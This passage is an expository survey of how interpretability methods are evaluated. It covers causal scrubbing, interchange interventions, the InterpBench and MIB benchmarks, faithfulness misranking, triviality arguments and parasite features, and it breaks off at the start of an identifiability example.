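Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The sequence "(())" is balanced. The sequence "())(" is not, although it starts with an opening parenthesis and has two of each kind, because the second closing parenthesis has nothing to close. The hypothesis has three claims:

1. Three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the sequence starts with "(" and has equal numbers of each parenthesis. The third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero.
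2. The first two heads use only what is stored at the first position, namely the overall proportion of opening parentheses and whether the first one is "(".
3. The third head works out, at each position, whether the depth there is negative.

The score is the share of performance recovered:

(L₀ − L_scrubbed) / (L₀ − L_model)

L_model is the network's ordinary loss, 0.0003, and L₀ is its loss when the experimenter shuffles the right answers among the sequences.

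| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

More specific hypotheses permit more replacements, so they have more opportunities to fail. Redwood Research concluded that its account was wrong in several small ways, because it either missed some paths or described some features imprecisely.

It is hard to tell how bad 72% is. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22. Since 26% of the sequences are balanced, a model that ignored its input and always reported a 26% chance would have a loss of only 0.57, or about 87% on the same scale. The scale makes every hypothesis look better because its zero point is the loss with shuffled answers, which is roughly 4.4 because the network is extremely confident. But that confidence also means that a modest number of mistakes is enough to raise the loss above that of a constant guess. The scrubbed network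 may still distinguish balanced from unbalanced sequences fairly well, which a constant guess can't do.

The second test concerned induction heads in a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. These heads are usually described as finding an earlier copy of the current token and repeating what followed it. Redwood Research turned this description into a hypothesis about which earlier results a head uses, and tested it on web text where continuing a repeated sequence is often helpful. The hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance.

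The researchers then revised the hypothesis to allow more information through. They let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let it use more of what the first layer writes at the current position, and added a special case for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. The usual account is therefore partly right but omits much of what makes these heads useful, and a test that only removed the heads would not have revealed this.

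The researchers later became less sure what such scores mean. One of them commented on the post that he or she regretted having thought the numbers were easy to interpret. An explanation scoring 95% would have seemed roughly right, but a lower score might mean anything from "missing minor factors" to "basically wrong". The same researcher recommended judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the network fail. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, said in a later review that the project's main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another commenter found that the algorithm for modular addition held up quite well under causal scrubbing, but that network is also a toy.

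### What a high score does not exclude

The altered hand-built network, with one output weight reduced to 0.5, shows that scrubbing can miss an error in a hypothesis. In this example, the hypothesis is the original same-or-different algorithm and the inputs are all 0s and 1s. Scrubbing replaces the first two hidden units with their values from an input that has the same B1, which leaves the value of a unchanged. It replaces the other two units in the same way, which leaves b unchanged. The network therefore gives the same answers as before, 75% of them right, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. Adding a node for the final answer doesn't help, because the new replacements mix inputs that have the same right answer and the average stays at 75%.

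Yet this network combines B1 and B2 by a different rule. Causal scrubbing doesn't detect the difference because it compares the network with itself, not with the algorithm's output. It tests whether the network treats certain inputs as equivalent, and both rules imply the same groups of equivalent inputs for B1 and B2. Interchange interventions also make changes that should alter the answer, and they detect the error, with an IIA of 0.75.

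Redwood Research lists several other ways in which a wrong or incomplete hypothesis can score well:

- **Correlated features.** If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't tell which one a component detects. If they usually do, it will only mildly penalize the wrong choice.
- **Opposing components.** A hypothesis that ignores components like the negative name movers scrambles them, which can improve performance and make up for something else that the hypothesis has missed.
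- **Harmful noise.** When two parts of the network vary together in a way that hurts performance, replacing them from separate inputs breaks the connection. The scrubbed network then does better than it should.

As a remedy, it suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. If the original hypothesis already includes everything that matters, the adversary will have nothing to add.

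Some hypotheses are difficult to test. The method replaces an activation only if another input in the data gives the node exactly the same value. If a node represents a continuous quantity, or a rare combination such as one name at three particular positions, the data may contain no such input. The method also traces every path through the interpretation separately, so computation can grow exponentially with the interpretation's size.

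### Networks with a known algorithm

A good test should accept true circuits and reject false ones. Researchers can't check whether a test does this on GPT-2 small, because they don't know the model's true circuits independently of the tests. They have therefore built networks whose algorithms they know in advance.

Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, compiles a program in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer implements the program by construction. However, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers look little like trained ones. Most of a compiled transformer's weights and activations are zero, and none of its features overlap. A method could succeed on compiled transformers because of these properties.

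Another way is to train a network to contain a given algorithm. Interchange intervention training roughly reverses DAS by fixing the alignment and training the weights until the network and the algorithm respond the same way to interchanges. Its weakness is that it never intervenes on components that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, so these can still affect the output. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2 and one component computes it. A second component could add x to the output and a third could subtract it. The network would still give the right answers, including under every interchange on the first component, even though the other two components each affect the output.

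Gupta and colleagues' stricter version penalizes this. Its loss has three terms:

1. When training interchanges a component that corresponds to a variable of the algorithm, the output should change as the algorithm's does.
2. When it interchanges any other component, the output should stay correct for the base input.
3. Without any intervention, the output should be correct.

Training continued until the network passed every check of the first two kinds on validation data. Across 16 tasks, components outside the intended circuit had much smaller effects after strict training than after the older method, which left some with large effects.

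InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. The algorithms for 85 come from Tracr programs, and the last network contains a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues used some of the networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which removes connections whose replacement makes little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand gave much less clear results.

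### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a shared benchmark with two parts. One compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding a single variable of an algorithm. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and also include an InterpBench-style network with a known IOI circuit.

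For circuits, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the answer to an altered version of the question. N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. A circuit with f = 0 has recovered nothing, and one with f = 1 matches the full network.

Choosing a single circuit size would be arbitrary, so each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the connections. The benchmark plots f against size. The area under the curve, called CPR, is larger when the circuits perform well. The area between the curve and 1, called CMD, measures how much the circuits' behavior differs from the network's, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues separate the two measures because researchers had used "faithfulness" for both.

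The separation matters in practice because a circuit can be good at the task but a poor account of the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, in which the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43. On average, those circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, relative to the ablated model. Leaving out components that work against the right answer can produce such a circuit.

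Most of the successful methods are forms of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, instead of patching them one by one. Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs, a version that averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs, does best overall. The table compares some of their results for IOI. The last column, for the network with a known circuit, gives the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one outside it.

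| Method | CMD on GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Recovery of the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but was the worst at recovering the known circuit, scoring below random. Information flow routes, which link components by the similarity of their activations, scored badly on faithfulness but matched EAP-IG-inputs on recovery. The two measures were taken on different networks, so the results don't strictly conflict. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a method with excellent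 faithfulness scores has found the right connections.

The other part of the benchmark uses IIA for most tasks. One task tests the hypothesis that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The base is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. With DAS, such interchanges produced the predicted answer 65% of the time at the best layer of Llama 3.1 and 35% at the best layer of the smaller Gemma 2. The models may add in some other way, or DAS may have failed to find the variable, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

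Results were better for multiple-choice science questions, where the variable was the position of the right answer. The best layer of Llama 3.1 reached 84% with DAS, 82% with ordinary neurons and 67% with features from a sparse autoencoder. Mueller and colleagues conclude that these features are no better than neurons for this purpose. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm's predictions, but this can also lead to spurious successes. The benchmark also discards questions that the model gets wrong, so a high IIA is not evidence of how the model makes mistakes.

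### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng and colleagues (October 2026) test whether faithfulness is a reliable way to choose between two circuits with the same number of connections (or, for one task, heads). They measure each circuit's faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, mainly by how close its output probabilities are to the full model's. They then measure how often each circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. If the circuit with the higher faithfulness does worse on the new prompts, the pair was misranked.

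Four of the 14 tasks use circuits that people found in trained language models: IOI, Docstring, Greater-Than (completing a date range with a later year), and forming acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench. The faithfulness score uses resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation, while the measure on new prompts always uses resampling, with three different source prompts. For Greater-Than, the researchers count correct answers instead of agreement with the model.

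The first experiment used alternatives to each known circuit, made by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with others chosen at random. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. With resampling, the score misranked 4% to 8% of the pairs of alternatives on each of the four language-model tasks. With zero ablation, the share of misranked pairs on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair was worse by 25.52 percentage points on average.

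The second experiment compared circuits found by four automatic methods. These are the results for pairs of circuits from the same method on the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in held-out performance in brackets.

| Search method | Misranked with resampling | Misranked with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 44.1% (4.07 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10 points) | 37.6% (1.44 points) |
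| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87 points) | 39.9% (1.40 points) |
| Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep | 13.2% (1.96 points) | 42.9% (11.75 points) |

The 11.75 points are the largest average loss for any method and ablation in this experiment, so they don't represent the whole study. They are also an average over the misranked pairs only. Since the held-out measure always uses resampling, part of the loss comes from the difference between two kinds of ablation. Someone who thinks zero ablation is the right standard could argue that the held-out measure misranked the circuits.

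The results with resampling avoid this problem, but the losses are small. With 100 prompts and three sources for each, one changed answer changes the score by a third of a point on a task with one answer per prompt. An average loss of one or two points is therefore about three to six answers out of 300, and some of the misrankings could be sampling error. In the first experiment, though, 333 of the 2,879 pairs misranked with resampling on the language-model tasks involved a loss of at least five points.

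Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may score well because it tolerates the replacements, not because it does more of the original computation. Resampled activations can also cause this, because an activation that is normal for one prompt may be disruptive in another.

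To test this explanation, they took 100 pairs misranked by faithfulness and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits, without changing the circuits themselves. In 96 cases, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both the validation prompts and the new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect the ranking, but the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair and included only misranked pairs. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

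Even the held-out measure can't identify the true circuit. On one InterpBench task, the planted circuit reproduced 97.78% of the network's answers, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG reproduced all of them. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the outputs without recovering the mechanism. Their study shows that faithfulness can be a poor guide even to behaviour, which is easier to measure than mechanism.

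### Whether planted circuits resemble learned ones

InterpBench is only useful for judging methods if its networks resemble normally trained ones in the ways that matter. As evidence that they do, Gupta and colleagues report two ways in which InterpBench networks are closer to normally trained networks than Tracr networks are. The distribution of their weights is much more similar, and in 11 randomly chosen cases, their accuracy changed more similarly when components chosen by ACDC were ablated.

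This makes them better test subjects than compiled networks, but strict training removes much of what makes real circuits difficult to analyze. It penalizes any component outside the circuit for affecting the answer, whereas GPT-2 small has backup heads that nobody would have planned. Each InterpBench network performs a single task, so it has too few features for them to overlap much. Its IOI circuit has three steps, each assigned to a whole layer, while Wang and colleagues described seven groups of heads. A person or a language model wrote each algorithm in advance, so the benchmark can't include mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

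Geng and colleagues' results suggest that this makes the planted circuits easier to evaluate. Across search methods, faithfulness with resampling misranked 18.0% of pairs on the four language-model tasks and 8.7% on InterpBench. The figures were 27.6% and 12.0% with mean ablation, and 41.2% and 28.9% with zero ablation. The two sets differ in their tasks, models and candidate circuits, so the gap may have other causes. Still, finding a planted circuit is probably the easier problem, so failing at it counts against a method. A method that succeeds may still fail on a network that learned its own algorithm.

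## How a false claim can pass the tests

Hilary Putnam's 1967 account of computation required only a mapping from a system's physical states to the states of a computation. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that such a mapping almost always exists, so every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states.

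We can describe a rock warming in the sun as if it were a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states in four successive minutes, r1, r2, r3 and r4, are all different. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, just as the machine does. We could do the same for any other sequence, because we choose the definitions after seeing what the rock did.

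In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Philosophers call arguments like this triviality arguments, because saying that a system implements a particular program means very little if every system implements every program.

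David Chalmers replied that such mappings describe only what a system happened to do. A computation also implies what would have happened under other conditions, and our definitions of A and B don't cover the states the rock would have gone through if a cloud had hidden the sun. Chalmers found that covering those other conditions wasn't enough by itself, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can do so for any automaton without inputs. So he also required separate parts that affect one another in the right pattern.

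Interchange interventions test what a network would do if one of its parts had a different value. Whether this protects causal abstraction from the problem we saw with the rock depends on what counts as a part, and an alignment map can define parts almost as freely as we defined A and B.

### Any network can match any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves a triviality result for neural networks. Suppose an alignment map can be any one-to-one function that gives a layer's activations new coordinates. The theorem says that any network then matches any algorithm for the same task on every interchange intervention, provided that five assumptions hold:

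1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. All finite pieces of text do, for example.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activations lead the network to that answer without a tie.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
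5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof relies on the fact that the network never uses most of its possible activations. A list of inputs can produce only a list of activation states, even if we include the states that interchanges produce. But if activations can be any real numbers, a layer has more possible states than any list can hold. The map can treat the unused states however it needs to. For a single layer, the construction goes like this:

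1. Give each state that the network reaches new coordinates, chosen so that every coordinate identifies the state by itself. Because different inputs give different states, each coordinate now contains all the information about the input, including the value of every variable in the algorithm.
2. Assign one coordinate to each variable, and leave at least one unassigned.
3. Consider an interchange of one variable. Its coordinate now identifies the source, while the unassigned coordinate still identifies the base. Together, the coordinates determine what the algorithm would answer after this interchange.
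4. If no input produces this combination of coordinates, let the map translate it back into an unused activation state from which the network gives that answer. At least one such state exists by the third assumption. A small enough change to it leaves the answer the same, so there are enough of these states for every combination to have its own.

Without an intervention, translating into the new coordinates and back changes nothing, so the network gives its usual answer, which is correct by the fifth assumption.

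The map is in effect a lookup table. For each combination of base and source, it contains the algorithm's answer and activations that make the network produce that answer. The network only has to tell inputs apart and be able to produce every answer. Each coordinate the map produces depends on the whole layer, so Chalmers could object that these coordinates aren't real parts of the network. The same objection would apply to the coordinates that a rotation produces, and without rotations, researchers would miss variables that share neurons.

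The original hand-built network for the same-or-different task violates the second assumption because it has the same hidden activations on (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). This rules out a match with an algorithm that stores the first input value, A1, and does all its comparing later. With (0, 1, 0, 0) as the base, taking A1 from the first of these inputs should give "different", and taking it from the second should give "same". But the two inputs give identical hidden activations, so an interchange has the same effect with either one as the source, and no map, however complicated, can produce both answers.

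Transformers seem to lose much less information. The paper also proves that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations in every layer, if we ignore rounding.

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs. The paper compares the construction to extreme overfitting, so experiments are needed to determine whether the problem matters in practice.

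### Perfect scores in untrained models

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* used a reversible neural network as the alignment map. Because this network can run backwards, an experimenter can translate activations into new coordinates, change one coordinate, and translate the result back. Adding layers or units makes the map more flexible.

The first experiment repeated the search for B1 and B2 in small networks trained on the same-or-different task. IIA fell substantially by the third layer with rotations, much as Geiger and colleagues had found, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the reversible network. Someone who had used only rotations might have concluded that the later layers no longer represent the two relations separately, but that conclusion depends on the choice of map.

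In a network with random weights, the most flexible map, a reversible network, reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% at the first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. This was the best of five runs, but it was measured on examples the map had not seen in training. For the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, IIA always stayed near 50%, even with the reversible network. Further experiments suggested that the map wasn't flexible enough, because the activations seemed to contain the identity.

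The second experiment used the IOI task and a simpler algorithm than Wang and colleagues proposed. This algorithm's only intermediate variable records the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the second name recurs, so the algorithm outputs the first, "Juana". If the first name recurs, it outputs the second.

The interventions were at the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learn the task. But with an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was 100% for every model size before the language models had any training. An untrained model can't complete these sentences, but its activations still distinguish one sentence from another, and the map learned to find activations that make the model output the right name.

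The two smallest models had a lower IIA after training than before it, so a higher IIA didn't go with greater ability. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but its IIA with the eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. With a linear map, its IIA rose roughly in line with its accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end.

This seems like a good argument for linear maps, since a score that rises as the model learns is more informative than one that is always 100%. The paper also calls the argument appealing but gives no formal justification for it. It reports that IIA with the linear map sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even that map may have learned part of the task.

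The paper calls this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, every algorithm matches. Between these extremes, more flexible maps generally give higher scores, and there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Researchers who used probes had the same problem and never agreed on a solution.

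Philosophical claims about representation face the same risk. Geiger and colleagues point out that what an internal state represents often depends on which algorithm the system implements. If almost any map between a network and an algorithm counts as an implementation, we may make far too many claims about what the network represents.

### An illusion along one direction

A linear map can still give misleading results, even though it can't contain an arbitrary lookup table. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described one such "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). As Sutter and colleagues explain it, the illusion combines a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output with one that can affect the output but doesn't vary with the input, so it normally does nothing.

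A network with three hidden units is enough to show this. Let the input be a number x, and let

- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- output = 2·h2 + h3

The output always equals x and comes entirely from h3. The table shows what happens when the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5.

| What the experimenter interchanges | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
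| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h3 | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

Interchanging h1 or h2 alone does not change the output. Interchanging the direction halfway between them gives exactly the source's output, so this direction passes the test. It passes because the experimenter measures a difference in h1 and, by moving along the halfway direction, adds part of that difference to h2.

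Makelov and colleagues argue that such a direction doesn't show how the network works. The example supports this, because the network never uses h2 to carry information about x. The intervention creates a new route from the input to the output and doesn't change the route through h3.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in January 2024 to the 2023 version of the paper. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. According to Sutter and colleagues in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the reply's main point is that a faithful representation can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore. In the last row of the table, for example, the network stores x in both h1 and h3, so its activations vary exactly along the direction halfway between them. Half of that direction has no effect on the output, but it would be odd to call the direction an illusion for that reason. Sutter and colleagues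 add that Wu and colleagues attribute some of the illusions to particular evaluation methods and think the verdict depends on how we define causality.

Wu and colleagues seem to be right that an ignored component isn't enough to make a direction spurious. But their reply doesn't show that the direction between h1 and h2 is genuine. Comparing the states that the interventions produce is a better way to distinguish the two cases. The network computes (5, 0, 5) whenever x is 5, but no input gives (3, 2, 1). This comparison isn't decisive in general, because combining parts of two inputs can produce a state that no input gives even when the alignment is correct.

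### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, which they call a parasite feature. It also combines a direction that separates the inputs with one that steers the output, but the two directions only have to be causally unrelated. The first may be useful to the network, and the second may be active.

The main example is a language model with an added neuron that encodes the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections. An algorithm could use gender to determine the number of the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent model of English works like this, but a competent model may well have a direction that makes verbs plural, because it has to handle plural subjects such as "keys". An alignment map can connect the gender neuron to that direction.

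For example, suppose the gender neuron's activation, g, lies between 0.95 and 1.05 for women and between −1.05 and −0.95 for men. Let s be the position along the direction that controls the verb. The model prefers "are" when s is above 0.5 and "is" when s is below −0.5. All the subjects are singular, so s is always −1 before any interchange. The map reads g, and whenever an interchange changes g, it also changes s by k times as much.

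With k = 1.5, the interchanges work as follows:

- If the base is about a man and the source is about a woman, g rises by at least 1.9. So s rises by at least 2.85, to 1.85 or more, and the verb becomes "are".
- If both are about men, g changes by at most 0.1 and s by at most 0.15, so the verb stays "is".

Any k between about 0.79 and 5 would work. A smaller k might not move s far enough to change the verb, and with a larger one, the small differences between men could change it too. Sutter and colleagues prove a general theorem for invertible linear maps. Its main condition is that

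gap / spread > (reach + threshold) / separation

The gap is the smallest distance from any state to a threshold for changing the output (0.5 in the example), and the spread is the largest difference within a class (0.1). The reach is the largest size of s (1), the threshold is 0.5, and the separation is the smallest difference between the classes (1.9). So the left side is 5 and the right side is about 0.79.

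The proof also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state, which is that the model gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. An interchange that uses the base as its own source changes nothing, so the model's ordinary answer must already match the algorithm's. The gender algorithm doesn't meet this condition, because the model still writes "is" after an ordinary sentence about a woman, and anyone who checked the model's ordinary answers would reject the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues consider this example harmless anyway, because no researcher would propose such an algorithm. The danger comes from parasites that support a plausible algorithm.

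Sutter and colleagues' plausible example is carrying the one in two-digit addition. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had already tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses a carry variable, and the results for rotations were disappointing. Sutter and colleagues tried a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. They interchanged only one of those two coordinates. Once the new map was trained on 34,400 pairs of problems, interchanges with it changed the answer as predicted far more often than interchanges with rotations did.

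This result could mean either that Llama represents the carry in a way that rotations can't capture, or that the map connected the presence of a carry to an unrelated direction that changes the answer by 10. IIA alone can't show which explanation is correct.

### Restricting the maps

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This excludes lookup tables of the kind in the theorem and reduces the computation needed for the search. But it requires an assumption about how networks store information, which is one of the questions that interpretability research is supposed to settle.

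It is hard to say how often this assumption is wrong. Researchers have found that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, but these findings may be compatible with it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes Olah and Jermyn's argument that a linear feature can have several dimensions, as long as features behave linearly when we add or scale them. A linear map that assigns several coordinates to a variable could therefore still find a circle.

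Restricting the maps to rotations doesn't exclude parasites either, though it makes them harder to produce because a rotation can't amplify differences. In the example with g and s, interchanging the direction halfway between them would raise s only from −1 to about 0, which isn't enough to make the verb plural. But Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce parasites if the classes are far enough apart.

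This seems to happen in practice. The team measured how much interchanging gender changed the relative odds of singular and plural verbs, using a logarithmic scale on which 2.5 means about a twelvefold change. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the rotation scored slightly higher, with 2.53 against 2.46. So a rotation gave gender substantial control over the verb in both models, and someone who considers rotations safe would have no warning that the result could be misleading.

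### Comparing with untrained networks and nonsense algorithms

Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network with the same architecture. If the untrained network scores as high as the trained one, the score is not evidence about what training produced. This comparison would have immediately revealed the problem with the perfect IIA on IOI, and it takes little compute because it doesn't require training another model.

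A high baseline doesn't show that the claim about the trained network is false. The trained network might implement the algorithm even if the map is flexible enough to match the algorithm to any network. The researcher would then need a stricter test.

A low score from an untrained model doesn't rule out a false claim either. The direction that makes verbs plural may exist only because the model learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. An untrained model might therefore score badly on the gender algorithm while the trained model scores well, which would look like evidence that the trained model implements that algorithm.

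A better control for parasites is to keep the trained network and test it against an algorithm that makes no sense. Sutter and colleagues did this for addition in Llama. They fitted maps under which removing a carry should lower the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. If the number is 7, an answer of 91 should become 84 instead of 81. The maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every number. Nobody thinks that Llama adds 7 when it carries, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that it has a carry variable.

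This is perhaps the most convincing of their tests, but it counts more against the method than against the specific claim. Llama could have a real carry variable even if the map is flexible enough to find nine false ones. The comparison is also fair only if the nonsense algorithms are about as hard to match as the real one.

### Testing on new kinds of input

A lookup table should fail on cases that aren't in the table. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports another IOI experiment in which none of the names in the test sentences had been used to train the map, and IIA was then low. The earlier map had apparently learned how to make the model produce particular names, not how the model finds the right one.

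This supports a proposal by Geiger and colleagues that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalization and prediction. Their approach doesn't require deciding in advance how networks store information. A complicated map is acceptable if it helps us predict how the network will behave in new situations. If it only reproduces the cases used to build it, we have learned nothing about the network, even if the map satisfies the formal definition.

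A failure on new inputs is hard to interpret. The map may have been trained on too few examples, or the network may use the algorithm only for some inputs. Researchers also have to decide which differences from the training inputs matter. The maps for untrained networks passed on ordinary held-out examples but failed on inputs with new names.

Parasites can pass even a test with new words. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and complete a statement about the overall sentiment. The model's answer should depend on the adjectives, but the map linked sentiment to the topic, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. They trained the map on nouns such as "movie" and "meal" and on different adjectives from those in the test. On sentences about concerts and breakfasts, switching the topic still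 made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer.

The map generalizes because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction that affects its judgement of sentiment. The map is wrong only in connecting the two. Ordinary sentences would expose this error, since the algorithm implies that the model should call a delightful meal negative. But ordinary additions can't expose a false carry variable, because the carry algorithm gives the right sums.

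### Testing whether the network needs the variable

If a network uses a variable, removing it should usually hurt performance. Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace they had found with their map at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, then measured how well the model could still add.

| What they removed | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The subspace from the map | 98.8% |
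| Random two-dimensional subspaces (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

About half of all two-digit additions involve a carry from the ones column, so a model that had lost its only carry variable should make many more mistakes. The model barely got worse, which suggests that the subspace can control the answer but that ordinary addition doesn't depend on it.

Sutter and colleagues note that language models can compensate when researchers remove a component, as GPT-2 small does with its backup name movers. A small drop in accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace, but doesn't prove it. The accuracy was also slightly lower than with random subspaces, so the subspace may contribute slightly.

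The test also requires a task the model can already do. Sutter and colleagues couldn't apply it to the gender algorithm because the model doesn't follow that algorithm and so has no performance to lose.

### Examining the geometry

The last remedy is to look at how the directions a map has found relate to each other. The linear part of Sutter and colleagues' map covers only two coordinates, so they could plot its effects on a plane. They moved the activations of a randomly chosen addition problem to one point on the plane after another and recorded how the answer changed.

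Problems with a carry lay towards one end of a diagonal, and problems without one lay towards the other. The answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. All the original problems lay in the middle region, where the answer didn't change. So, as we would expect from a parasite, the coordinates that separated the problems were not the ones that affected the answer. The plot for gender and verb number looked the same.

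For comparison, the same kind of map was fitted to subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. Sentences with singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region that produces plural verbs. A single direction could both separate the sentences and control the verb. This comparison shows that the method doesn't make every variable look like a parasite.

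The plot still needs interpretation. Sutter and colleagues regard a right angle as one sign that two directions are unrelated, but its absence doesn't rule out a parasite. The plot could also mislead if the network keeps several copies of a real variable, since moving one copy might leave the answer unchanged. Even if the plot reveals a parasite, the network may still have the variable in a form that the map can't find. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that Llama could represent the carry nonlinearly. Researchers would need a more flexible map to look for such a representation, but that map would also be better at finding parasites.

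## Whether independent analysts reach the same explanation

Two researchers can study the same network, make no mistakes, and still report different explanations.

Independent analysts may disagree because several explanations pass the tests equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests. If it isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't settle the disagreement.

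The researchers may also describe the same explanation differently. In the hand-built same-or-different network, one could define B1 as 1 when the first pair matches, and the other as 1 when it doesn't. They would still make all the same predictions.

The analysts may instead have chosen different settings. For example, zero ablation and mean ablation led to opposite conclusions about that network's first two hidden units.

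### Counting the explanations of a small network

XOR is the task of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do it with four hidden units:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h4 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- output = ½(h1 − 2·h2) + ½(h3 + h4)

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. We count an output above 0.25 as "yes". If we set h3 and h4 to 0, the output for "yes" drops to 0.5, but every answer is still right. The same is true if we set h1 and h2 to 0 instead.

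A researcher who finds the circuit with h1 and h2 will report that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. A researcher who finds the circuit with h3 and h4 will report that it checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. These algorithms are different, but both circuits reproduce all the network's answers. The circuits are the same size, so a preference for simpler explanations doesn't help choose between them.

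Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such cases exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is small enough to list every circuit. They then followed the two usual strategies for finding an explanation:

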